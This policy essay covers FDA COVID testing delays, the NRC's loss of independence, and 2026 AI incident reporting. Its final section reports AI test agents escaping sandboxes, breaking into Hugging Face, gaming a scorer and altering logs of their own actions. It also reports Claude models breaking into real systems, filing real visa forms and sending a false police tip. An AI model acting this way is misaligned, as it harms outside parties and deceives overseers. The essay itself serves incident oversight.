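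The FDA authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine on December 11, 2020, three weeks after Pfizer applied. This speed is evidence against the explanation that fear of another drug disaster controlled the agency. Such fear should have made the FDA slowest with vaccines, because governments planned to give them to hundreds of millions of healthy people and even a rare side effect would have had many visible victims. The FDA had also authorized the CDC's test within a day and allowed antibody tests onto the market without review.

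The comparison is imperfect because the vaccine makers had run trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, which no test developer had done in February, and a different part of the FDA reviewed vaccines. The public was also waiting for the vaccine decision and would have noticed a delay. That fits a narrower version of the blame theory, in which officials avoid whichever error the public is watching for. In mid-February, few people outside the laboratories knew that the FDA's rules were holding back tests. The agency changed course within days of the laboratories' complaints.

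A second explanation is that the emergency declaration, which was meant to speed up tests, slowed them down because it led the FDA to demand permission it had not demanded before. Gibbs and Javitt support this, as do Evans and Clayton and the letters that laboratories sent at the time. It explains why laboratories that freely made tests for other infections could not use their own for COVID-19, but not why home tests were approved slowly or how the CDC's kit became contaminated.

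The official reviews mostly point to a third cause, the lack of a prepared plan. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the country had relied on a single test from the CDC and had no federal plan in case it failed. The FDA dealt with test developers and had little contact with the laboratories that ran the tests. Many laboratories did not know that they could apply for an EUA. Until that February, applicants had to apply on paper. The FDA division that reviewed the tests normally handled about 100 applications a year, but it was soon getting more than 100 a month. It had no national strategy for deciding which tests mattered most, so at first it reviewed them all.

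The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization Assessment*, which the agency commissioned from the consultants Booz Allen Hamilton, reached similar conclusions. Its three priority recommendations, all of which the FDA accepted, were a better computer system for tracking applications, a plan for moving staff in an emergency, and a framework for checking tests for new diseases. None addresses whether laboratories should have needed permission at all. The FDA itself thought Congress should set common standards for all tests, including those that laboratories make for themselves, while Gibbs and Javitt drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same events.

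The FDA's demand for EUAs and the missing plan explain most of the delay in February 2020, and each made the other worse. The failure of the CDC's kit would have done less damage if laboratories had been free to use their own tests, and the demand for EUAs would have mattered less if a second manufacturer had had a working kit ready. Caution best explains why the FDA refused the laboratories' request in the last week of the month, when it knew that the kit had failed. That refusal lasted at most five days, but caution may also be why the agency wanted EUAs in the first place. Caution probably did more of the damage in 2021, when approvals of home tests were still slow even though the FDA had published a standard for them, but the agency was also overloaded.

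### What has changed since

The FDA's authority over laboratory-developed tests changed repeatedly. In August 2020, HHS announced that the FDA could not require review of these tests without first making a formal rule. In October, the FDA stopped reviewing them, even for laboratories that wanted an EUA for the legal protection it gave. HHS ordered it to start again in November. A year later, under President Biden, HHS withdrew the 2020 policy, and the FDA again expected laboratories to seek EUAs.

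In 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have phased out its general tolerance of laboratory-developed tests. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, and the agency rescinded it that September (Abram, 2025, *FDA's Latest On Emergency Diagnostics And A No-Frills Rescission*). Outside emergencies, laboratories are therefore roughly where they were before the pandemic. The court held that the FDA had no authority to regulate their tests as medical devices. That reasoning would seem to prevent the agency from demanding EUAs as it did in 2020, but the case was not about an emergency.

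The policy that GAO had asked for also arrived in September 2025. FDA's *Consideration of Enforcement Policies for In Vitro Diagnostic Tests* (2025) lists what the agency will weigh before it tolerates unreviewed tests in an emergency:

- how urgently the public needs tests
- the benefits and risks of using unreviewed ones
- whether authorized tests can meet the demand
- whether anything would limit the harm from false results, such as an experienced manufacturer or an independent government check

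The FDA intends to stop tolerating unauthorized tests once authorized ones can meet the need. In February 2025, when the FDA had issued only a draft, GAO rated its own recommendation as partly addressed.

These are sensible questions, but the document is not binding and sets no numbers or deadlines. It might not have helped much in early February 2020, when the FDA thought dozens of laboratories were testing and so would have answered the question about supply wrongly.

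### An emergency procedure written in advance

The evidence supports a more specific procedure that takes effect unless somebody stops it. Suppose the FDA had adopted this rule in 2019. After the FDA authorizes the first test for a new disease, the test's maker must report every day how many laboratories are using it. If fewer than half of the laboratories that received the test are using it ten days after shipping begins, any laboratory certified for complex work may use its own test. The laboratory must send the FDA its data within 15 business days, and a government laboratory checks a sample of the tests. The permission lapses after 90 days unless the FDA publishes a reason to renew it.

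The CDC began shipping its kits on February 6, so the ten days would have ended on February 16. Only seven public health laboratories were using the kit five days after that, so the permission would almost certainly have taken effect on February 16, 13 days before the FDA acted. It would have come up for renewal on May 16, August 14 and November 12. By November, officials already thought the risks outweighed the benefits, but the FDA's actual permission lasted another year. With a renewal due, they would have had to let the permission lapse or defend it in public.

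The rule would not have allowed the antibody tests onto the market, because it covers only laboratories already subject to federal inspection. Experience with the FDA seems to matter a good deal. Among the developers who answered the inspector general's survey, 20 of the 22 who had been through both an EUA and an ordinary FDA review got an EUA for their first COVID-19 test, compared with 64 of the 159 who had no experience with the FDA. The respondents were not a representative sample, but the gap is large. The inspector general suggested that the FDA consider certifying laboratories for emergency work before the next outbreak.

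A fixed trigger could allow testing when it is unsafe, for instance when a false result would lead doctors to give a dangerous treatment. The FDA should therefore be able to block the permission, as long as it publishes its reasons within a day or two. Officials would then have to justify stopping the tests, whereas in 2020 laboratories had to persuade officials to allow them. The rule also wouldn't provide samples of a new virus or a second factory. The inspector general recommended looking into contracts with manufacturers before an emergency and a federal program to check tests for everyone. Without such measures, many laboratories would have had permission to test but no working test.

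Automatic permission also depends on being able to undo a mistake. The FDA can tell laboratories to stop using a bad test, and doctors can retest the patients they can find, but nobody can take back a vaccine after the injection. For a product like that, an emergency procedure can still prepare reviewers, data and factories in advance, but approval should wait for the agency's decision.

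## Whether an agency needs independence from the president to keep its lessons

An emergency procedure is useful only if officials still follow it when the president doesn't want them to. For decades, Congress shielded some regulators from this pressure by letting the president fire their leaders only for misconduct or neglect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had this protection from its creation, and lost it while rewriting most of its rules. Accident data can't yet show whether reactors have become more dangerous as a result. But events since 2024 show which requirements an agency will give up under presidential pressure, and what can still prevent that.

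### How the president took control of the NRC

Congress acted first, telling the NRC in the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024 to regulate efficiently and help new reactors get built, while still protecting the public.

President Trump then issued executive orders, which are instructions to federal agencies that need no vote in Congress. One from February 2025 required independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. According to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC can publish a draft only after White House reviewers agree to it, and the president settles any dispute that the NRC and the reviewers can't resolve. Executive Order 14300, from May 23, 2025, required the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, with proposals due in nine months and final rules in eighteen.

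On June 13, 2025, the White House fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner who had spoken out against staff cuts, by email. Geiger (2026) notes in *The transformation of the NRC* that no president had dismissed a sitting commissioner before. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had long wanted lighter safety rules, resigned that summer. She gave family reasons, but two people told Camacho that she was protesting or expected to be fired herself. Three commissioners remained, the minimum the NRC legally needs to act.

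More than 500 of the NRC's roughly 2,800 employees left during 2025, including its most senior staff official and its general counsel. Officials from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, joined a committee that steers the NRC's reforms. By January 2026 the NRC had five commissioners again and a new chairman, Ho Nieh. He had worked at the agency for more than 20 years and is the first former resident inspector to lead it.

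### What the Supreme Court decided

A president can normally fire the head of a federal agency for any reason. Since 1935, though, the Supreme Court had let Congress make exceptions for agencies run by a board or commission. One such agency was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. By law, the president could remove its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic members and told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in the lower courts.

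On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, the president. In its view, officials who write binding rules, judge cases against companies or take them to court use that power on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to dismiss them. The three dissenting justices answered that the Constitution has no clause on removing such officials and that early American leaders disagreed about their removal.

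The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar protections, which now look legally weak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Like the FTC, the NRC writes binding rules and enforces them against companies, so it is hard to see how its commissioners could keep their protections. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in a separate decision the same day, because of the bank's distinct history.

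A president can therefore fire commissioners who refuse to license a reactor. But the ruling left in place the laws on when commissioners may license one, and their replacements must follow those laws too.

### The rules the NRC is rewriting

By August 2026 the NRC had issued more than 20 draft rules under the executive order. The largest, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, is 553 pages long, and the public had 45 days to comment on it. Nieh said in July that the commissioners would consider a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. The order's eighteen-month deadline passed on November 23.

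| 2026 | Main changes | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| March | A new, optional way to license reactors of any type | Final |
| April | Fewer fixed procedures for licensing hearings that nobody contests | Final |
| May | A separate licensing route for very small reactors | Proposed |
| June | Fewer reports from facilities that handle nuclear materials | Proposed |
| July | The 553-page licensing package | Proposed |
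| July | An end to the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" | Proposed |
| July | Narrower environmental reviews | Proposed |
| About September | Looser deadlines for dismantling closed facilities; new groundwater protections at some uranium sites | Proposed |
| October | Use of safety evidence from reactors that other departments have approved | Final |
| November | A narrower role for the reactor safety advisory committee | Issued, but not in force before late January 2027 |

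Most of the licensing package adds options. For example, a company could propose its own safety criteria in place of the NRC's fixed limits, or use quality-control methods from other industries. But it would also remove some requirements, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Designers would no longer have to analyze an accident in which a control rod shoots or drops out of the reactor core if they can justify studying a different one. Plant owners could make more changes without asking the NRC first. A permit for a reactor site would no longer expire after 20 years, but its owner would have to update old safety and environmental information before relying on it.

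The radiation proposal would keep the legal dose limits but remove companies' general duty to reduce doses further wherever that is reasonable. NRC officials say this duty has led to excessive caution about very small doses. Another proposal would ease the rules on drug testing and on fatigue among plant workers, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes*.

Most of these requirements are not lessons in the sense used here, because nobody has traced them to an accident. Emergency planning is the clearest exception, since the Action Plan that followed Three Mile Island led to new emergency plans and regular exercises. The licensing package would keep the general duty to protect people in an emergency but loosen requirements for public alert systems, changes to emergency plans, and exercises before a plant opens. Reactors of any size could use a plan scaled to their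 own risk. We can't tell from the text of the rule whether this would keep the lesson in a more sensible form or let plants slowly stop practicing for an accident they don't expect.

The October rule covers designs that the Department of Energy or the military has already authorized and tested. The executive order said the NRC should look only at new risks and not revisit those that these departments had already addressed. The NRC's final rule is milder than the order. A company may cite the earlier authorization as evidence, but it must show how that authorization meets the NRC's own requirements and account for any change in the design, site or hazards.

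It is unclear how closely NRC staff will check such designs. David Wright, who chaired the agency in 2025, told senators that an Energy Department adviser had expected it to "sort of rubber-stamp" them. Wright said he had objected. Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that the adviser had only suggested that the two agencies do their reviews at the same time.

The November rule concerns the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that Congress created to advise the commissioners. The committee would concentrate on first-of-a-kind designs, emerging safety issues and other matters where its advice is most useful, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supports the change. But reactors with familiar designs can also have hidden dangers, such as the corroded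 lid at Davis-Besse. The committee could still take up a problem like that as an emerging issue if someone had already noticed it.

### The case for presidential control

Supporters can point out that some of these rules had gone a long time without serious review. The NRC says that most of its regulation on what a construction application must contain has not changed since 1968. Congress limited a reactor's first license to 40 years for antitrust and financial reasons, not for safety. The NRC also admits that it had not prioritized some of the changes in the licensing package until the executive order "catalyzed" them. It estimates that the package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion, or $802 million discounted at 7 percent a year.

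Some of the changes also come from experience. While two reactors were being built at the Vogtle site in Georgia, the owner needed NRC approval for changes that may not have mattered for safety. The NRC now proposes to let companies make more such changes without a formal exemption. If these changes don't matter for safety, the agency is loosening a rule because of what it learned.

An older argument concerns accountability. The Supreme Court's majority quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that putting several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". An FDA reviewer or an NRC commissioner gets blamed for accidents but not for delays, while voters can blame a president for expensive electricity as well as for a meltdown. The Kemeny commission, which investigated Three Mile Island, also wanted the NRC to have a single head whom the president could remove.

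But an elected president is not the only one who can clear out old rules. A 2019 law told the NRC to write the licensing framework that it finished in March 2026, 21 months before the legal deadline. Supporters can fairly answer that it finished early under the executive order. Earlier presidents also ordered reviews of old rules, mainly at agencies whose heads they could fire at will, but those reviews achieved little. The power to fire people was evidently not enough without deadlines and sustained attention.

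White House control can also slow an agency down. NRC commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion reactors in May 2025. It went to the White House in July and was still there the following February.

### The case for independence

Three former NRC chairs, Stephen Burns, Allison Macfarlane and Richard Meserve, warned in July 2025 that mixing promotion with safety could mean "corner-cutting at best and catastrophe at worst". According to ExchangeMonitor's *Independence needed for NRC, former chairs say* (2025), they also accepted that the agency's processes could improve and praised the ADVANCE Act.

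*The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), by the legal scholars Rowell and Mathews in The Regulatory Review, gives the fullest version of the argument. They argue that losing independence puts more weight on the other safeguards when those are already weak, though it doesn't make an accident inevitable. The NRC has lost experienced staff just as companies are applying to build unfamiliar reactors, and the president wants quick approvals. They add that many companies have relied on the NRC's caution for so long that they no longer know how to do serious risk analysis themselves. An overworked agency will find it easiest to approve applications if its leaders can be fired for rejecting them.

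Officials may give in to the White House before anyone threatens them. In February 2026, Columbia University's energy policy center brought together former NRC commissioners and senior staff for a private discussion. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarizes the discussion without naming the speakers. One participant thought Hanson's removal would make commissioners more careful about resisting the White House. Another feared that staff would stop raising problems if they doubted their managers would back them.

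In the best reply to the argument about accountability, a third participant said that the people who weaken a rule will probably have left government before anything goes wrong. If a weaker rule takes effect in January 2027 at a plant with 30 years left to run, a president who leaves office in January 2029 will be in office for only two of those years, or about 7 percent of the added risk. If the rule applies to a reactor that opens in 2033, that president will have left before any of the added risk begins. But the savings and new construction jobs can come while the president is still in office.

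The same objection applies to commissioners, who serve five-year terms. Independence helps with long-term risks mainly by protecting the career staff, who stay longer and remember more, from leaders who fear for their jobs. It doesn't make an agency immune to other pressures. The NRC was fully independent when it let Davis-Besse run longer, partly to save the owner money.

### Whether stricter licensing made reactors safer

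The case against involving the Energy Department in the NRC's work would be stronger with evidence that reactors became safer after Congress separated nuclear regulation from promotion. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) comes closest to looking for such evidence. The "triangle" was the alliance between electricity companies, the old Atomic Energy Commission and a friendly congressional committee, which broke up during the 1970s.

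He studied 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020. Plants must report certain safety problems to the NRC, such as unplanned shutdowns and safety equipment failures. He counted each reactor's reports by month, then checked whether reactors that had faced more scrutiny during licensing later had fewer problems. He accounted for each reactor's age and size, its builder's experience, its type of owner and the politics of its state.

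Reactors whose operating licenses had taken longer to review did file fewer reports. A review that lasted 1 percent longer went with about 0.4 percent fewer reports. The average review took 21 months for reactors licensed before the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971 and 82 months for those that applied after it, or 3.9 times as long. The expected number of reports therefore changes by a factor of:

3.9^(−0.4) ≈ 0.58

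That is a drop of 42 percent, in exchange for about five more years of review.

Benson tried five other measures of scrutiny, including the time taken to review construction permits and the number of documents that state governments filed, and found no relationship with any of them. Testing six measures makes a chance result more likely, but this one is still unlikely to be due to chance (its t-statistic is −3.9, and researchers usually look for anything beyond about −2). A more serious problem is that long reviews weren't always strict. Companies that ran short of money or expected less demand let their applications proceed slowly, and their engineers may have used the extra time to fix faults. Benson does not claim to have shown cause and effect, and few of the reported problems were serious.

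His study also can't show what splitting the agency did, because it compares American reactors with one another, and they all got the new regulator on the same day in 1975. The study offers modest support for the idea that careful licensing improves safety, but no evidence about a president's power to fire commissioners.

### What can still protect a lesson

The FDA's history suggests that an agency can keep a lesson without being independent. Presidents have always been able to fire its commissioner, yet companies must still prove that their drugs work, because Congress wrote that requirement into law in 1962. Most of the NRC's lessons have less protection. Its governing laws require "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", but the details, such as emergency exercises, are largely in regulations that the agency can rewrite. Congress could put more of those details into statutes, but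 they would then be hard to change even when they were out of date. It could instead require the agency to explain, before dropping any rule that came from an accident, why the same accident could not happen again.

Courts can enforce such a requirement if somebody sues. In the 1983 airbag case, the Supreme Court ruled against an agency under direct presidential control because it had failed to explain its decision. Since a 2024 decision called *Loper Bright*, judges have also decided for themselves what a law means, instead of accepting any reasonable reading by the agency. Rowell and Mathews think this will stop presidents from imposing the most convenient reading. But courts usually act after the agency has made its decision, and judges have no special skill at weighing the risks of a reactor design.

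Judges and the public also need to see the agency's real reasons. NRC commissioners have traditionally explained their votes in writing, but one participant in the Columbia discussion expected the agency to start keeping those explanations confidential, perhaps for 20 years or more. The public can't see what the NRC and the White House say to each other about a draft. Published reasons can still matter under presidential control, as they did when critics attacked the NRC's first argument for ending its aircraft rule.

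Congressional hearings can bring out information that an agency would rather not publish. At a Senate hearing, Wright described the "rubber-stamp" conversation, and another commissioner gave the figure for staff losses in testimony. Commissioners now risk being fired for speaking this frankly.

Insurers have money at stake whoever is president. A 1957 law requires reactor owners to buy private insurance and share the cost of a large accident among themselves. Rowell and Mathews expect insurers to raise premiums, especially for companies that can't show careful risk analysis. That would give companies a reason to keep a precaution after the NRC stops requiring it. But the law caps what the industry must pay, so premiums won't reflect the full harm of a very large accident.

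Congress can also change how a commission votes. No more than three of the NRC's five commissioners may belong to one party, but three are enough to do business, so a president can run the agency with members of one party by leaving the other two seats empty. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring more members to be present or more than a simple majority to approve an action. If the NRC needed four members present, a president who fired both commissioners from the other party would leave the agency unable to act until the Senate confirmed a replacement, which might prevent it from responding to an emergency. Congress could apply the higher threshold only to votes on repealing safety rules, though that would also make outdated rules harder to remove.

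### What this means for an AI regulator

If Congress creates the agency Khanna wants, with power to write rules and license models, the president will almost certainly be able to fire its leaders at will. The same goes for Sunstein's commission and any regulator with similar powers that pending AI bills might create. Congress can still call such an agency independent and give its members fixed terms, but it shouldn't count on either to protect them from being fired.

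A board that only finds the causes of AI accidents and makes recommendations has a better chance of keeping its members protected from removal by the president. The Supreme Court left room for protecting officials who exercise "no part of the executive power", and such a board might qualify. But it would probably need to demand documents from companies, and a court could treat those demands as enforcing the law. Congress should therefore write the statute so that the board can keep working if a court strikes down its members' protection.

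The argument for presidential accountability is somewhat stronger for AI than for reactors. Companies release a new model within months, so a president who weakens a safety rule is more likely to still be in office when the harm appears. Accountability to voters may be enough protection against fraud, hacking and other harms that voters can see and survive. It offers little protection against a catastrophe, which a later election can't undo.

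A new AI agency would also have less to fall back on if a president turned against it. The NRC lost about 18 percent of its staff in a year, but it still had 50 years of written rules and accident reports, and the industry had its own inspectors at INPO. In an AI agency's first years, much of what it had learned would be unwritten and known only to a few specialists, whom AI companies would be glad to hire. The agency would need a public register of its rules and the reasons for them from the start, so that its findings would remain available even if a later administration rejected them.

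## How AI incidents are reported and investigated now

An AI agency could keep a register of lessons only if someone told it when AI systems went wrong. In 2026 the companies that build these systems mostly decided for themselves what to disclose and to whom. The incidents below happened while companies were training or testing their models, so outsiders had little chance of noticing them.

### The incidents of 2026

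In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, meaning they could use tools and take many steps without a person directing them. They were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but hundreds of agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI later let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes their findings. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers to the test without solving the problems properly. They spent most of their effort tricking the automatic scorer into accepting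 those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to check its own systems, and on July 20, a week after the attack ended, it concluded that its agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after.

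OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Staff traced a June 27 alert from a monitoring tool to agents in a test, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on July 5, staff discovered that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. The company took the software offline, made some fixes and resumed testing on July 7, the day before the attack began.

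The incident response leaders either did not know about the message board at the time or did not see why it mattered. The 1977 warning from Davis-Besse was missed in much the same way.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs, which started on July 23. By the next day Anthropic had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude that the test environment had no internet access, but a contractor's environment was connected by mistake. The company notified the three organizations on July 27. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

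One company's disclosure led another to find three older incidents within three days. This is only one example, but it is good evidence that sharing reports is worthwhile.

In July, Anthropic thought the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in how the models behaved. By September it had searched far more records and counted four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It now identified two faults in the models' behavior: they interpreted evidence selectively to justify what they were doing, and they were reckless. If the inquiry had ended in July, other developers might have learned only to check their network settings.

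On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more incidents, which it considered much less serious. In one test, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them.

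In another test, which involved randomly selected websites, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it briefed the White House and notified every agency involved.

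| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When those affected learned the cause | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 8–13 | Hugging Face reported the breach; OpenAI traced it to its own agents | July 20 | Both companies, and METR and Redwood Research for one week of events |
| Three break-ins during tests of Claude | From April | Anthropic, July 23–24 | July 27, for the two that Anthropic could reach | Anthropic and its contractor |
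| 20 visa applications | May and August | Anthropic | By October 9 | Anthropic |
| False police tip | July | Anthropic, late September | Early October | Anthropic |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices as outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. METR called this access an excellent precedent, and it is more than most companies have allowed.

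But OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at July 7 to 13, which left out the warnings in May and June, so they could not judge why the company had let the tests continue. OpenAI covered those months in its own report. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents, although an investigator would want to know whether different wording might have prevented the attack.

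### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the best-known American law on AI incidents, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind the law as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while giving public bodies the power to check what the companies say.

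State officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident makes it easy to see why. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this leads to death or injury
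- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about, meaning harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and there is no sign that the damage came close to $1 billion, which leaves the clause on deception. The agents altered records of their own actions, which looks like a way around the company's controls. But they did it to fool the test's scorer, and officials could reasonably decide that this did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. Someone who thinks that any agent able to hide a week-long attack is inherently dangerous would read the clause differently.

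A threshold based on deaths and injuries is a poor way to find near misses. It would have excluded both events at Davis-Besse and even Three Mile Island. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor was wrong to veto his broader bill, SB 1047, two years earlier. OpenAI also wants a stronger law and asked California for one a month after the breach (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

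A high threshold can be reasonable, since a small state office could be overwhelmed by trivial reports. American nuclear plants once produced about 1,800 incident records a year, and AI agents carry out far more tasks than a power plant has pumps and valves. A lower threshold would work only if the state had people to sort the reports, and Ziosi and colleagues list this sorting among the choices California still has to make.

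New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report. It takes effect in January 2027, so it did not apply to any of these incidents. Illinois has adopted a framework modeled on California's.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI. California's own law did not cover the incident, even though OpenAI is a California company. But GovAI notes that the European rules do not require an independent investigation or make companies share what they learn with other developers.

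Legal deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident. The false police tip went unnoticed from July until late September, and Anthropic told the police in early October, so it may well have met a 15-day deadline if one had applied. Most of the two-month delay that annoyed the police came before the discovery, so a shorter deadline would have saved only days. If the penalties for missing it were heavy, a company might prefer not to search its old records. To shorten the delay before discovery, the law would have to require companies to monitor their tests.

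### What Washington has asked for

The federal government moved quickly after Anthropic's October disclosure. The White House had just set up a task force on advanced AI called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's preferred term for AI. On October 9 the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Hoefer reports that the task force, at its first formal meeting a few days later, put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

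Congress has not passed a law requiring companies to obey this demand, but June's export controls on Anthropic give them reason to take it seriously. Companies still can't easily comply, because nobody has said which "incidents" they must disclose or whom to notify.

The day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offered some answers in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing test environments.

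The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so a criminal tricking a model into stealing data isn't primarily a control incident. The AI system causes a control incident, unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. The definition applies whether or not the agent affects anyone outside the company.

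A "control near-miss" is an event that created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one, which is narrower than the usual meaning of a near miss. When OpenAI's agents took over internal software in June, that was already a control incident under the federal definition, though most people would call it a near miss because the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. A company following the guidance would have had reason to tell the government before the attack on Hugging Face began.

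The break-ins during Claude's tests are harder to classify. They probably meet the definition, because it also covers implicit limits, and the agencies give the example of an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake. But Anthropic had instructed the models to break into a machine and had not limited where they could look, so a company that wanted to avoid reporting the break-ins could argue that the models did as they were told.

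The agencies also ask companies to keep evidence. According to Hoefer, companies should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, write a report afterwards, and strengthen their controls before resuming work. Tamper-resistant logs matter more for AI than for most technologies because AI agents may try to alter the records themselves. OpenAI's agents, for example, ran what METR and Redwood Research called a large project to alter the logs of their actions.

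A company that followed the guidance would also run drills, give outsiders a way to report problems, and limit its agents' network access to an approved list where possible. The agencies have put off creating a scale for incident severity. Without one, each company must decide for itself whether an agent's actions were "significant" enough to report.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, describes a workshop the agency held in May with more than 400 participants. It lists future work, including updating NIST's general advice on cybersecurity incidents and clarifying who is responsible for what among developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users. The workshop took place before any of the 2026 incidents became public, so NIST was not merely reacting to them.

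### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI argues in a brief that reporting rules should ensure that someone outside the company learns of an incident, investigates it and uses the results. The table matches each of the brief's seven recommendations with a problem from 2026.

| Recommendation | A problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI did not stop its tests after the June alert, and no outsider knew about it |
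| Cover training, testing and internal use | All the incidents above happened before or outside ordinary use by customers |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI chose which week the outside researchers would study |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face announced its breach four days before OpenAI told it who was responsible |
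| Specify which data developers must keep | Agents altered records of what they had done |
| Test safe harbors to encourage early, candid reports | A frank report can become evidence against the company |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Nobody outside OpenAI has the job of confirming its fixes |

The second recommendation corrects an understandable assumption in some earlier work that the danger would come from products the public could use. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), for example, compares AI with nuclear power and aviation, and argues for compulsory reporting of incidents after a model's deployment. A system limited to deployed models could have missed the Hugging Face breach, which was mostly driven by an unreleased research model.

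The fourth recommendation might be the hardest to carry out. An agent submitting a form can look just like a person using a browser, and an agent that has escaped its test environment has no reason to keep a label that identifies it. Better record-keeping by developers may help more, because OpenAI found the agent responsible by examining its own systems.

Near-miss reporting also has a drawback. Companies would have to decide which of millions of odd actions posed a foreseeable risk, and a cautious legal department might report them all. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* uses a broad definition that covers both events that caused harm and events that could have. That is the right scope for learning, but a regulator would probably want full reports only on events above a certain severity, and a count of the rest.

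### Calls for an NTSB for AI

GovAI's proposal for independent investigations does not specify who would conduct them. In September a group of experts called for a new federal agency to take on that role, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026).

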